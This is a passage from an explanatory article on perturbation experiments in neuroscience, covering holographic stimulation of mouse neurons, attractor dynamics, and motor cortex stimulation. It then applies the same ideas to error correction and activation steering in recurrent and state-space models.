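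Unlike an electrode, holography lets the experimenter choose which entries of the perturbation *d* to change, although the control is imperfect. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) reports that a neuron's response halved when the spot of light was 5 micrometres to one side, or 20 micrometres too high or too low. On average, slightly fewer than half of the targeted sites produced an active neuron.

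### Replacing an image with light

In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested whether holographic stimulation could substitute for an image. They searched the genomes of more than 600 marine microbes for a better opsin and found ChRmine, which produces large currents and precisely timed spikes. They then trained seven mice to lick for water when they saw vertical stripes and not to lick when they saw horizontal ones. In each mouse, they picked about 40 neurons that responded more to vertical stripes and about 40 that responded more to horizontal ones.

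One mouse told the two groups of neurons apart in the first session in which the researchers drove them without an image. The other six could do this only after several sessions in which the researchers drove the matching neurons while showing very faint stripes. The five mice followed for several weeks chose correctly 89.5% of the time with light alone and 91.1% of the time with real stripes.

The mice received the same rewards and punishments on light-only trials as on trials with images, so they could have learned to respond to two arbitrary sensations. To test this, Marshel and colleagues drove groups of neurons they had never stimulated before, about 30 micrometres away in depth. Three mice immediately responded correctly to the new groups. A fourth did so even though the researchers never paired its new groups with images. Random groups of neurons worked much less well. Only three of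 the seven mice learned to tell two random groups apart, and the skill did not transfer to new random groups. Weaker stimulation may explain part of the difference in the trained mice, since a smaller share of the neurons in the random groups responded to the light.

The researchers also recorded neurons that they had not stimulated. They trained a classifier on those neurons' responses to real stripes, then applied it to trials with light stimulation and no stripes. When they drove neurons tuned to one orientation, the classifier could identify that orientation, because other neurons tuned to it had become active too. This happened even in mice that had never learned the task. When they drove random groups of neurons in those mice, the classifier did no better than it did without stimulation.

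The classifier was almost always right with about 20 stimulated neurons, and the mice's performance levelled off at a similar number. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish groups of just two neurons in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex. That result rests on 24 trials in one mouse and 23 in the other, with *p*-values just below 0.04.

In Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds* (2019), senior researcher Karl Deisseroth asked why random firing doesn't make us hallucinate all the time if 20 or so cells can create a perception. His team theorises that the cortex may operate close to the most sensitive setting that still avoids false alarms. Random firing in a group of *N* independent neurons fluctuates by an amount that grows with √*N*, so a threshold just above those fluctuations would filter out the noise while still letting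 relatively few cells trigger a perception. For a group of 10,000, √*N* is 100, or 1% of the group.

### Choosing the most influential cells

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) used a similar task but tried to drive as few neurons as possible. They identified the "Go ensemble", a group of about 14 neurons that tended to fire together when the mouse saw the stripes that signalled it should lick. They then used a statistical model of which neurons predicted one another's activity to pick out the ones most likely to activate the rest.

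The researchers lowered the contrast of the stripes until the mice often made mistakes. They scored performance as the percentage of correct licks minus the percentage of wrong ones. In six mice, driving two of the selected neurons while the stripes were on the screen raised the score from 58% to 83%. On trials with a correct lick, the number of active neurons in the Go ensemble rose from about 4 to 10. Driving other members of the ensemble barely changed that number.

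In a separate test with clearer stripes, the researchers drove 6 to 13 neurons from outside the ensemble. The score fell from 82% to 67%, and the Go neurons responded much less to the stripes. This is weaker evidence that behaviour depends on the ensemble, because a burst of unrelated activity might also distract the mouse or disturb its vision in other ways.

When no image was shown, stimulating the two selected neurons activated the whole ensemble on only about 5% of attempts. Performance on those attempts was 71%, compared with 18% when the ensemble responded only partly. But the researchers could not assign these trials at random and instead sorted them by how fully the ensemble responded. A more alert mouse might have been more likely both to activate the ensemble and to lick. The experiment is therefore better evidence that two well-chosen neurons can strengthen a response to a faint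 image than that they can replace the image.

### Making a mouse act as if it were elsewhere

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested whether mice use this activity to decide what to do. The mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to stop in an unmarked reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times for sugar water. The trial failed if they licked too often elsewhere or ran into the far wall. Before stimulation, they succeeded on 61% of trials.

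When a mouse reached the middle of the track, the researchers spent one second driving place cells that normally fired in the reward zone. An average of only 15 of these cells responded, but the mice licked more before they reached the zone. The increase tended to be larger when more of the targeted cells responded, and the number that responded accounted for about a third of the variation between sessions. Driving a larger number of non-place cells did not increase licking.

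The researchers also used light to drive cells that normally fired near the start of the track. The mice then ran past the reward zone more often than when the researchers drove reward-zone cells. Sometimes they stopped in the zone but did not lick in time. They behaved much as they would if they were still near the start, which makes it less likely that the light simply triggered licking or excitement about a reward.

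Driving the 15 or so place cells suppressed some of the other place cells that were active around that point on the track. This weakened the competing signal about where the mouse really was, which may have helped the stimulation change behaviour. The stimulation also had lasting effects. Over successive trials, the mice began to slow down before they reached the point where the light came on, as if they expected it. After sessions in which reward-zone cells were stimulated, the mice licked less in the real reward zone, and many place cells had shifted their firing towards the middle of the track. Later trials therefore tested a brain that earlier stimulation had changed, as also happens in long experiments using electrodes.

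### How few active neurons a mouse can detect

Dalgleish and colleagues asked how many neurons must fire for a mouse to notice anything. In the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, they chose neurons with plenty of opsin, regardless of what those neurons encoded. The mice first learned to lick when light flooded the area. The researchers then dimmed this light over many sessions, switched to holographic stimulation of 200 neurons, and finally tested groups as small as five.

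When Dalgleish and colleagues targeted 200 neurons with light, trained mice licked on 88% of trials, compared with 11% without stimulation. The researchers measured how many targeted neurons actually fired, and estimated that mice began to detect the stimulation at about 14 active neurons and that detection levelled off at about 37. The threshold fell with practice.

These figures are for a trained mouse that has to report only whether something happened. They don't show how many neurons the cortex needs to represent a touch, or whether the stimulation felt like a touch. Fourteen neurons is also not a strict minimum, because Dalgleish and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which animals detected strong electrical stimulation of a single neuron. In those experiments, detection depended on the type of cell and the timing of its spikes as well as on the number of cells.

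### Competition between similar neurons

Marshel and colleagues found that driving neurons with one preference activated others that shared it. Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, found nearly the opposite when they drove one neuron at a time in the same area. They called their method influence mapping:

1. Show an awake mouse images and record what each neuron prefers.
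2. On some trials, use two-photon light to make one chosen neuron fire while the images are on the screen.
3. Compare the activity of its neighbours with and without the light.
4. Repeat for many neurons, and relate each neuron's effect on another to how similar their preferences are.

The stimulated neurons were excitatory, but on average they suppressed their neighbours. Suppression was strongest between neurons with similar preferences. Excitatory neurons can suppress their neighbours because they also excite inhibitory neurons. If one neuron adds 1 to its neighbour's input directly, but also excites inhibitory neurons that subtract 3, its overall effect is −2. Recordings of natural activity would not easily reveal this suppression, since two neurons with similar preferences tend to fire together whenever their preferred image appears.

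Competition of this kind could help the cortex distinguish similar images. Suppose stripes tilted by 10 degrees excite neurons that prefer 0, 10 and 20 degrees. If the neuron that prefers 10 degrees suppresses the other two, the population repeats less of the same information, and its response is easier to distinguish from its response to stripes tilted by 20 degrees.

The number of stimulated neurons may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that the same circuit in the visual cortex can promote or suppress activity for a given orientation, depending on how many neurons preferring that orientation the experimenters stimulate. In *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, Sadeh and Clopath (2020) used simulated networks to show how the pattern of connections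 also changes one neuron's influence on another. The experiments differed in visual input too. Chettih and Harvey stimulated neurons while the mouse was looking at images, whereas Marshel and colleagues measured the spread of activity without an image.

### When silencing one area disrupts another

Many experiments remove activity instead of adding it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed that silencing a brain area can stop an animal from doing a task even if that area performs no part of the task.

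Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes the accident that led to the discovery. The researchers had trained rats to press a lever in a particular pattern. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, the drug Katz and colleagues used in monkeys, the rats could no longer do it. One injection accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so the researchers used a toxin to destroy that part of the brain completely, and the rat could still perform the pattern.

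To find out why, Otchy and colleagues studied songbirds. A brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that helps to control song. Temporarily silencing Nif made the birds sing badly. Destroying it also disrupted their song, but the song recovered without further training. HVC stopped working normally when Nif went silent, but after the permanent damage it recovered within days, along with the song.

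For example, suppose a neuron in HVC needs a total input of 10 to fire, and it receives 6 from the circuits that specify the song and a steady 6 from Nif. Silencing Nif leaves only 6, so the neuron stops firing even though the input that specifies the song is unchanged. Neurons tend to become more excitable when their activity stays too low. If the neuron's threshold falls to 5 over several days, the remaining input is enough to make it fire, and the song returns. In this example, Nif helps keep HVC working but does not specify the song.

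The same problem could affect experiments with light, which can silence neurons within milliseconds. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, told The Scientist in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that people might have suspected such effects at a distance, but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

### Separating direct effects from spreading ones

Comparing temporary silencing with permanent damage helps, but recovery after damage is ambiguous. The area may only have supported other circuits, or it may have contributed to the behaviour before another area took over. *Methods matter* illustrates the second possibility with rapid eye movements, which the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger. Permanent damage to either area alone causes only a temporary problem, while damage to both causes a lasting one.

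A lasting loss is easier to interpret, because a temporary disruption of other areas would not explain it. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* found that mice with small areas of damage in the barrel cortex remained worse at judging where an object was, although they could still detect it.

Slowing the onset of silencing is another possible control, because it gives other circuits time to adapt. The onset would probably have to be very slow, since muscimol takes minutes to spread through tissue and still disrupted the rats' lever presses, and HVC needed days to recover. Dimming the light over a few seconds may avoid a burst of activity when silencing ends, but that is too short for adjustments that take days. If silencing lasts for days, other areas also have time to take over, so a slow onset has the same ambiguity as permanent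 damage.

Recording elsewhere in the brain provides more direct evidence. Suppose silencing area A changes the activity of area B. If B recovers while A is still silent, and the behaviour returns as B recovers, the original problem probably came through B. The recordings have to cover individual neurons, because opposing effects could partly cancel in an average. In monkeys, *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* found that silencing a small patch of cortex with light had mixed effects on neurons farther away.

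*Multiscale chemogenetic dissection of fronto-temporal top-down regulation for object memory in primates* combines several of these checks. The researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys with a drug that acts on an engineered receptor. The drug impaired memory for objects, but it had no effect before the neurons carried the receptor, or in a task that required the same movements and decisions without memory. The effect spread to connected areas, and brain scans showed which ones had become less active. Recordings from one of these areas, the temporal cortex, showed that silencing mainly weakened the neurons' memory signal and largely spared their response to the picture itself.

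Experiments with light need another control, because light can affect the brain even without an opsin. *Overcoming off-target optical stimulation-evoked cortical activity in the mouse brain in vivo* reports that light from an optical fibre caused strong unintended activity in the visual cortex of mice. Repeating the experiment in animals without the opsin can reveal such effects.

Otchy and colleagues' warning applies less strongly to the most selective holographic experiments. Many disturbances can make an animal fail at a task, but few would make a mouse lick early when one set of place cells fires and run too far when another does. Robinson and colleagues also stimulated a larger number of other neurons without producing the same changes. Activity still spread beyond the targeted cells, which may be how so few cells affected behaviour, but the result depended on what the targeted cells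 encoded.

### Light and current compared

Holography is far more selective than an electrode. It can drive neurons that prefer vertical stripes without driving neighbours that prefer horizontal ones. Calcium imaging shows which targets responded. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues suggest that electrical stimulation may work when it happens to activate the right ensemble.

The sizes of the two methods' effects are harder to compare. Activating about 20 well-chosen neurons with light was enough for mice to respond almost as accurately as they did to real stripes. Romo and colleagues' monkeys also did nearly as well when electric current replaced a vibration. Nobody knows how many neurons that current activated, and the animals, tasks and training all differed.

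Salzman and colleagues' motion experiments are stronger evidence in one way, because the monkeys gained nothing by responding to the electrical current, whereas Marshel and colleagues rewarded mice for responding correctly to the light. Most of the mice also needed practice first. Holography requires a foreign gene in the neurons and a clear optical path to them, so most of this work has been in mice.

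Holography can target individual cells, so researchers can use a decoder to choose which ones to stimulate. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* trained a linear classifier to predict from neurons in the striatum, a movement-related area deep in the brain, whether a mouse was pushing or pulling. The researchers then stimulated the neurons with the largest weights for each action while the mouse pushed or pulled. This resembles adding a steering vector along the direction a probe found. A large weight does not by itself mean that a neuron drives the action, since a decoder may use a neuron mainly to cancel noise it shares with others.

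## How recurrent circuits absorb, amplify or redirect a perturbation

Stimulating a circuit with light or current usually changes its activity for a few seconds at most. What happens to the change afterwards depends on the circuit's own connections. Linear algebra predicts how a small perturbation will develop, and it helps explain why some large ones have had almost no effect on animals.

### The course of a small push

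Take the general recurrent network *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)) and add a small perturbation *d*(*t*) to its state. One step later, the difference from the unperturbed network is approximately

*d*(*t*+1) = *J* *d*(*t*).

The Jacobian, *J*, is a matrix of slopes. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much neuron *i*'s next firing rate rises per unit increase in neuron *j*'s present rate. In an affine recurrence, *J* is the matrix *A*(*u*), and the formula is exact for pushes of any size. If the recurrence is state-dependent, *J* changes with the state, so the formula works only for small pushes.

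Most matrices have some directions that they stretch or shrink without turning. These are the matrix's eigenvectors, and the factor by which it stretches each one is an eigenvalue, *λ*. After *t* steps, a push along an eigenvector is *λ*ᵗ times its original size. It decays if *λ* is between −1 and 1, persists if *λ* is exactly 1, and grows if *λ* is larger. (A negative eigenvalue also reverses the push at every step, and complex eigenvalues make it rotate.)

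A push in any other direction is a mixture, and each part changes separately. Suppose *J* multiplies changes in one neuron by 0.5 and changes in a second neuron by 1 at each step. A push of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), then (0.25, 1), and after five steps about (0.03, 1). The network has absorbed almost all of the change in the first neuron but none of the change in the second, so someone recording only the first would conclude that nothing was left of the push.

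Eigenvalues describe what happens in the long run, but a push can grow before it decays. Suppose an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron each receive four times the excitatory rate minus four times the inhibitory rate, so both rows of *J* are (4, −4). Pushing only the excitatory neuron, by (1, 0), gives (4, 4) one step later. These two changes cancel at the next step, giving (0, 0). The push grew to more than five times its original size even though both eigenvalues are zero. Mathematicians call this non-normal amplification. It can happen only when a matrix lacks a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

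### Attractors

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a network returns after a small perturbation. A single unit with the rule *x*(*t*+1) = tanh(2*x*(*t*)) has two attractors, near 0.96 and −0.96. If the unit is at 0.96, a push of −0.5 moves it to 0.46, and it then returns through 0.72, 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.96. A push of −1.2 moves it to −0.24, and it then continues in the same direction through −0.45, −0.72 and −0.89 and settles at −0.96.

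The slopes explain the difference. Near 0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a small error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. At zero the slope is 2, so a small positive or negative value moves further from zero and keeps its sign. Zero is therefore the boundary between the two attractors, and a push changes which one the unit settles into only if it moves the unit across zero.

Separate resting states like these are discrete attractors. Other networks, such as the two-neuron network above, have a continuous line of resting states, called a line attractor. The first neuron always returns to its old value, but the second stays wherever a push leaves it, so successive pushes add up. This makes a line attractor useful for storing a quantity, such as a running total. The eigenvalue along the line has to be very close to 1, though. If it is 0.99, half the stored amount is gone after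 about 69 steps.

A network can hold a state for much longer than its individual neurons can. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2022) review how simple units whose responses to input fade quickly can maintain a state together. They credit attractor models with explaining how the brain keeps items in working memory, corrects errors and combines noisy cues over time.

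### Pushes that do not reach the output

A perturbation also has to reach the rest of the brain to matter. Let *W* be the weights with which a later area, or the spinal cord, combines a population's activity. A direction *d* is output-null if a push along it leaves the combined signal unchanged (*Wd* = 0), and output-potent otherwise. If two neurons both drive a muscle with a weight of 1, a push of (5, −5) is output-null and one of (5, 5) is output-potent.

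A push that is output-null now may affect the output later. Suppose the network's *J* turns activity by 90 degrees at each step, so that (5, −5) becomes (5, 5). The muscle receives no extra drive at first, then 10 extra units one step later. An experimenter therefore needs to know both *W* and *J* to predict whether a push will affect the output.

This distinction matters when an animal prepares a movement, because errors are harmless unless they will later affect the movement. The motor cortex model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* selectively removes errors along the directions that will become output-potent. It therefore predicts that activity will recover along those directions after a disturbance, which is consistent with an experiment on the premotor cortex of mice.

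### A plan stored in two hemispheres

In that experiment, published in 2016, Li and colleagues studied mice that had to remember a planned movement. The mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, neurons in a premotor area called the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) fire differently depending on which way the mouse is going to lick.

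Li and colleagues used light to silence much of this area in one hemisphere during the wait. When the light went off, the activity that specified the coming lick quickly returned, unless they had silenced both hemispheres. After they cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres, each hemisphere could still keep the plan on its own. So a mouse normally has two copies of the plan, and the intact copy restores the disrupted one.

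In a larger follow-up, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded an average of 71 neurons in each hemisphere at once. In 79 sessions with 27 mice, the difference in firing between left and right trials recovered to an average of 2.24 spikes per second by the end of the wait, compared with 2.87 on undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials after silencing and 83.9% without it. Recovery varied between sessions, and in some the plan hardly recovered.

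How well the plan recovered depended on how strongly one hemisphere relied on the other. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the difference between left and right trials a hemisphere kept while the other was silenced. Recovery was strongest in mice whose hemispheres both kept most of it. In other mice, silencing the left hemisphere also wiped out the plan in the right one, so no intact copy was left and the plan did not come back.

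These differences depended on which side the pole was on. It was on the mouse's right, so touch signals went mainly to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere was dominant instead.

For two copies to repair each other, the connection between them must be strong enough for the good copy to restore the bad one without letting the bad copy corrupt the good one. A fixed linear connection would always transmit both influences. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that the strength of the connection instead depends on the state of activity, which limits the effect of a silenced hemisphere on a working one. Mice with stronger gating of this kind also remembered better on ordinary trials. Artificial networks that the researchers trained to withstand disturbances also developed redundant, separable copies.

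### Two resting patterns or a continuum

A second copy explains where the lost information comes from, but not what kind of activity the circuit can sustain. Inagaki and colleagues studied this in the same area in 2019, using a similar task in which a sound indicated which way the mouse should lick. An input to a neuron usually affects its output for only about 20 milliseconds, according to the Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019), so something has to keep the activity going. Recordings from inside single cells showed no sign that the cells slowed down or fired in longer bursts during the wait, which suggested that the network sustains the activity.

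Two findings suggested that the network has discrete attractors, one for each direction. First, activity became more similar across trials as the wait went on. If it could rest anywhere between "left" and "right", random disturbances would have made it drift and the trials would have become more different. Second, when the researchers disturbed the activity with light, it returned to either the left pattern or the right one. A model with two attractors reproduced much of the data.

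Silencing both hemispheres resembles setting the state of the tanh unit to zero. The unit still has its two resting states, but it has lost the information about which one it was in, so even the smallest noise determines which one it settles into. Similarly, an attractor can restore a clean pattern that differs from the original.

### Pushing along a line and off it

*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested for a continuous attractor in the hypothalamus of male mice. The researchers recorded from neurons involved in aggression. Activity in some of these neurons builds up during a fight and fades slowly afterwards, which might reflect how aggressive the mouse is feeling. Mice cannot fight during holographic stimulation because their heads must be fixed. The researchers instead let head-fixed mice watch others fight, because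 this activates largely the same neurons.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the activity recorded while the mouse watched. The model found a slow dimension, along which activity persisted, and a fast one at right angles to it.
2. Pick five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the dimensions and responded reliably to light.
3. Remove the other mice, drive the five neurons for two seconds at a time with 20 seconds between pulses, and see where the whole population's activity goes.

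Pulses to the slow-dimension neurons added up. After each one, activity declined slowly but stayed above its starting level, and the next pulse moved it further along the line. Activity stopped moving further along after the third pulse, so the line has an end. Pulses to the fast-dimension neurons pushed activity off the line, but it soon returned.

The most informative test moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off. The activity returned to its new position rather than to the original baseline, as it would in a line attractor. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move the activity along either one.

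The persistence came from interactions between cells. It also appeared in slow-dimension neurons that the researchers had not targeted, even after they excluded all cells within 50 micrometres of a target. Across eight mice, the strength of these interactions accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly activity had faded after each mouse watched a fight.

The attractor is only approximate, because activity fades over roughly 50 to 200 seconds. In simulations, ordinary fast synapses could not produce such slow decay at the connection density that Vinograd and colleagues measured. Signals lasting about 20 seconds could produce it when combined with fast inhibition, and the researchers suggest that chemicals such as neuropeptides carry these signals. If so, part of the circuit's state is chemical, and firing rates alone do not capture it.

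The experiment shows that light can set the circuit's position along the line and that the circuit then holds that position for a while. Stimulation did not visibly change the mice's behavior, which is hard to interpret because their heads were fixed and they had no mouse they could attack, so there is no evidence here that the new position made them more aggressive.

### Large pushes that leave a reach unchanged

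In the motor cortex the animal's behaviour is easier to measure. O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, stimulated this area in monkeys while they reached for targets, and compared three ideas about how it works:

- The circuit can produce a great variety of patterns. Almost any push should then set off a long, complicated response.
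- Only a few dimensions determine how activity develops. Pushes within them should have lasting effects, and all others should fade.
- Signals from elsewhere force the activity along a set path. Every push should then fade quickly.

Researchers made excitatory neurons in two monkeys sensitive to light, then lit the tissue for 200 milliseconds at various moments in a reaching task. The light strongly changed the firing of neurons up to 2 millimetres away. It moved the population's state further than the distance between any two states in normal reaches. Yet the change disappeared soon after the light went off, and the monkeys reached as usual, except that they were slightly slower to start when the light hit the premotor cortex just as they got the signal to move.

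This rules out the first idea, but the speed of the decay is surprising. The push overlapped more than a random push would with the dimensions in which activity normally varies most. Activity along those dimensions changes slowly during a reach, so a linear model fitted to normal reaches wrongly predicted that the push would fade slowly too.

O'Shea and colleagues explain this with larger networks of 1,500 to 2,500 units. As in the brain, each unit either excites or inhibits all its targets, and excitation and inhibition are balanced. They confined the dynamics that generate the reach to a small subspace, with one dimension for every hundred units, and fitted the networks only to trials without stimulation. When they simulated the light as extra input to random excitatory units, the networks reproduced both the large initial push and its rapid decay.

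The push grows and then disappears, as in the pair of neurons with rows (4, −4). Exciting the excitatory cells raises the activity of both the excitatory and the inhibitory cells, and their effects then cancel. Normal activity also varies a lot along this shared direction, which is why the push seemed to overlap with task activity. But this direction has little influence on what the circuit does next.

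The push that remains after the cancellation is close to random, so little of it falls within a small subspace. If *K* of *N* dimensions matter, the part of the push within them is typically √(*K*/*N*) of its length. If one dimension in a hundred matters, that is a tenth. This may help explain why stimulating large numbers of neurons had so little effect on these monkeys, while stimulating about 20 neurons with matching preferences was enough to guide the mice in Marshel and colleagues' experiment. The species, brain areas and tasks also differed.

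The light experiments cannot distinguish the second idea from the third, since both predict that such a push will fade. O'Shea and colleagues therefore stimulated the motor cortex of two other monkeys with electrical current, which can alter movements. In some sessions the current visibly bent the path of the hand.

Current, like light, shifted the population's activity by much the same amount for every reach. But in many sessions current also drew the states for different reaches closer together, and this contraction lasted for hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped. If the variance among the states falls to 0.64 of normal, the distances between them shrink to 0.8 of normal.

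In the primary motor cortex, hand velocity changed more in sessions with more contraction. Contraction accounted for 63% of the variation in this change across 12 sessions, 11 with electrical current and one with light. The overall size of the shift in activity did not predict the change in the hand's movement. After the current stopped, the perturbed activity mostly followed the predictions of the model fitted to undisturbed reaches. This is evidence against a path imposed from outside, because the perturbation would then have faded.

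The link between contraction and movement is a correlation across a few sessions, and the model does not explain why current brings the states closer together. Still, the light experiment shows that steering along the directions in which activity varies most may do nothing, even though those directions are easy to find and often easy to decode.

### Why an affine recurrence cannot correct its errors

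Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change the state by a known amount and run the same input with and without the change. Chung, Choi and Kim did this in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), using small networks on tasks that require exact tracking. One task is like following three cups that someone keeps rearranging. The cups have six possible arrangements, each input is one of the six possible rearrangements, and the network has to output the current arrangement after each input.

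They also proved that an affine recurrence faces a basic limit on such tasks. The proof is short:

1. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be the states that represent the different arrangements. Take a sequence of inputs that brings every arrangement back to itself, such as swapping the same two cups twice.
2. Each step multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, so the whole sequence does too. Write its effect as *F*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*.
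3. If the network tracks the arrangements exactly, *F*(*c*₁) = *c*₁ and *F*(*c*₂) = *c*₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *A*(*c*₁ − *c*₂) = *c*₁ − *c*₂.
4. The same holds for every pair, so *A* leaves unchanged any direction that separates two arrangements, and any combination of such directions.
5. Now add an error *d* along one of these directions. The sequence gives *F*(*c*₁ + *d*) = *c*₁ + *Ad* = *c*₁ + *d*. The error comes back at full size.

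A graph of one unit's new state against its old state shows this result. A state that the update preserves lies on the diagonal, where new and old are equal. A straight line through two points on the diagonal is the diagonal itself, so a linear update that preserves two states also preserves every state between them, including the wrong ones. A curve can cross the diagonal at both points with a shallow slope if it is steep in the middle. The curve tanh(2*x*) does this at 0.96 and −0.96, so it preserves both states and shrinks errors around each.

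An affine network can shrink errors if it gives up preserving its states exactly, but then it shrinks the differences between those states too. Suppose two states are 2 apart, the error is 0.1, and everything shrinks by 10% per step. After ten steps, the states are about 0.7 apart and the error is about 0.035. The error is still a twentieth of the gap, so the states are no easier to tell apart, and any new noise is now larger relative to the gap than it would have been at the start.

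Affine networks can still work for a while under the theorem. Real networks make small errors at each step, and these add up without correction. If two states are 2 apart and the error grows by 0.01 each time the cups return to the same arrangement, the error takes 100 such cycles to reach the midpoint. In trained affine networks, Chung and colleagues measured when the typical error reached half the smallest gap between arrangements. On logarithmic scales, this time had a correlation of 0.87 with the length at which the network began to fail.

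### What happened to injected noise

Chung and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000, counting a length as passed if accuracy was at least 90%. In a separate test, they added a little random noise to the recurrent state at step 20 and compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same inputs. The table shows results for single-layer networks on the cup-like task. A ratio of 1 would mean that the error was the same size as the added noise.

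| Network | Recurrence | Longest length passed | Median error ratio | Step measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | did not learn the task | 0.26 | 60 |
| Mamba-3 | affine | did not learn the task | 0.94 | 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 100 | 0.47 | 100 |
| Token-gated network | affine | 500 | 400 billion | 500 |
| tanh network | state-dependent | 1,000 | 0.000005 | 1,000 |
| State-gated network | state-dependent | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1,000 |

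The two state-dependent networks removed nearly all of the error, most of it within tens of steps. They also passed the longest test on every task with every random seed.

The errors in the three Mamba networks also shrank, but so did everything else in the state, including the information about the cups, because each update multiplies every number in the state by a factor with absolute value below 1. The standard Mamba and Mamba-3 never learned this task with one layer, so their results show how the architecture responds to a disturbance, not how a network that can track the cups would respond. Negative Mamba, whose factors can be negative, did learn the task and is therefore a better example, though it failed beyond 100 inputs.

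The absolute size of an error can be misleading. The token-gated network's errors grew enormously, but it still passed tests on sequences of 500 inputs with one layer and 1,000 with two. The distances between its states grew along with the errors, so the states for different arrangements remained distinguishable for a long time.

A network can be nonlinear and still fail to correct errors. Networks that rescaled the whole state to a standard size at each step failed the task, although rescaling is nonlinear. Rescaling shrinks or stretches the state almost equally in the directions that matter, whereas the successful networks could treat those directions differently depending on the state. Even simple operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero, allowed a network to pass all 1,000 steps.

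Chung and colleagues trained these small networks from scratch on puzzles with a few exact states. The theorem also covers only a single recurrence, while a full language model has nonlinear steps between its layers. Adding a second layer helped some affine networks, though most still failed well before 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't imply that state-space models are bad at language, where a slightly wrong state may matter less.

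### Steering a network that corrects itself

Error correction makes a network more reliable but may also make it harder to steer. A recurrence that removes random errors along some direction will also remove a deliberate push of the same size along that direction. An affine recurrence does not selectively remove deliberate pushes, but for the same reason it does not selectively remove its own errors.

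Many researchers add a steering vector at every step instead of once. In the tanh unit, a push of −0.2 after every step lowers the state from 0.96 to about 0.67 and holds it there. When the pushes stop, the state returns to 0.96. With pushes of −0.3, the state keeps falling and crosses zero on the twelfth push. After that, it settles near −0.96 even if the pushes stop, whereas a single larger push of −0.5 has no lasting effect.

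In a network like this, steering strength does not reliably predict the size of the effect. A researcher who gradually raises it may see little change and then a sudden switch. In an affine unit with an eigenvalue of 1, by contrast, five pushes of −0.2 add up to exactly −1. Mamba's state would fall between these two cases, because a push fades along with everything else in the state but is not actively resisted. Lasting steering would therefore probably need repeated pushes.

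A perturbation along a line attractor can last because the circuit does not correct movement in that direction. Vinograd and colleagues found such a direction by modelling natural activity before they stimulated the circuit, and their pulses added up because each one pushed activity along it. In an artificial network, a researcher can calculate *J* directly and look for directions with eigenvalues near 1 that also affect the output.

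None of these experiments measured the trade-off. Chung and colleagues injected random noise without trying to steer their networks towards a chosen answer, and O'Shea and colleagues did not design their light stimulation to produce a particular reach. Some looped transformers rebuild content that researchers have edited, which is a sign of the trade-off in larger systems, and experiments that disturb game-playing agents mid-plan raise the same issue. A simple check is to stop pushing and let the network run for a while. If its behaviour reverts, the pushes were only holding the state in place.

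## Natural activity patterns and perturbations outside them

In O'Shea and colleagues' experiment, light shifted motor cortex activity by more than the distance between any two states in a normal reach. Many perturbations probably do something similar, because current and light excite neurons regardless of which ones normally fire together. Leaving the natural range is even easier in software, where a programmer can add any vector at any strength. Such perturbations may still change behaviour, but it is less clear what we can learn from that change about how the network normally works.

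### How factor analysis finds the activity manifold

Factor analysis, which Degenhart and colleagues used to realign decoders, is a common way to estimate the activity manifold in the motor cortex. It models activity as *x* = *Lz* + *m* + noise and assumes that the noise is independent across neurons. Under this assumption, any correlation between neurons must come from the shared signals *z* and the weights *L*.

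Suppose a shared signal has a variance of 1, and each one-unit increase in it changes the firing rates of three neurons by 2, 1 and −1 spikes per second. These numbers are the neurons' weights. The covariance of two neurons, which measures how much they vary together, is the product of their weights: 2 for the first and second, −2 for the first and third, and −1 for the second and third. An experimenter can recover the weights from the covariances alone. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third gives 4, the square of the first neuron's weight, and the other weights follow. The manifold is a line that runs through the average activity in the direction (2, 1, −1). With ten shared signals, it is a flat ten-dimensional region.

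### Learning inside and outside the manifold

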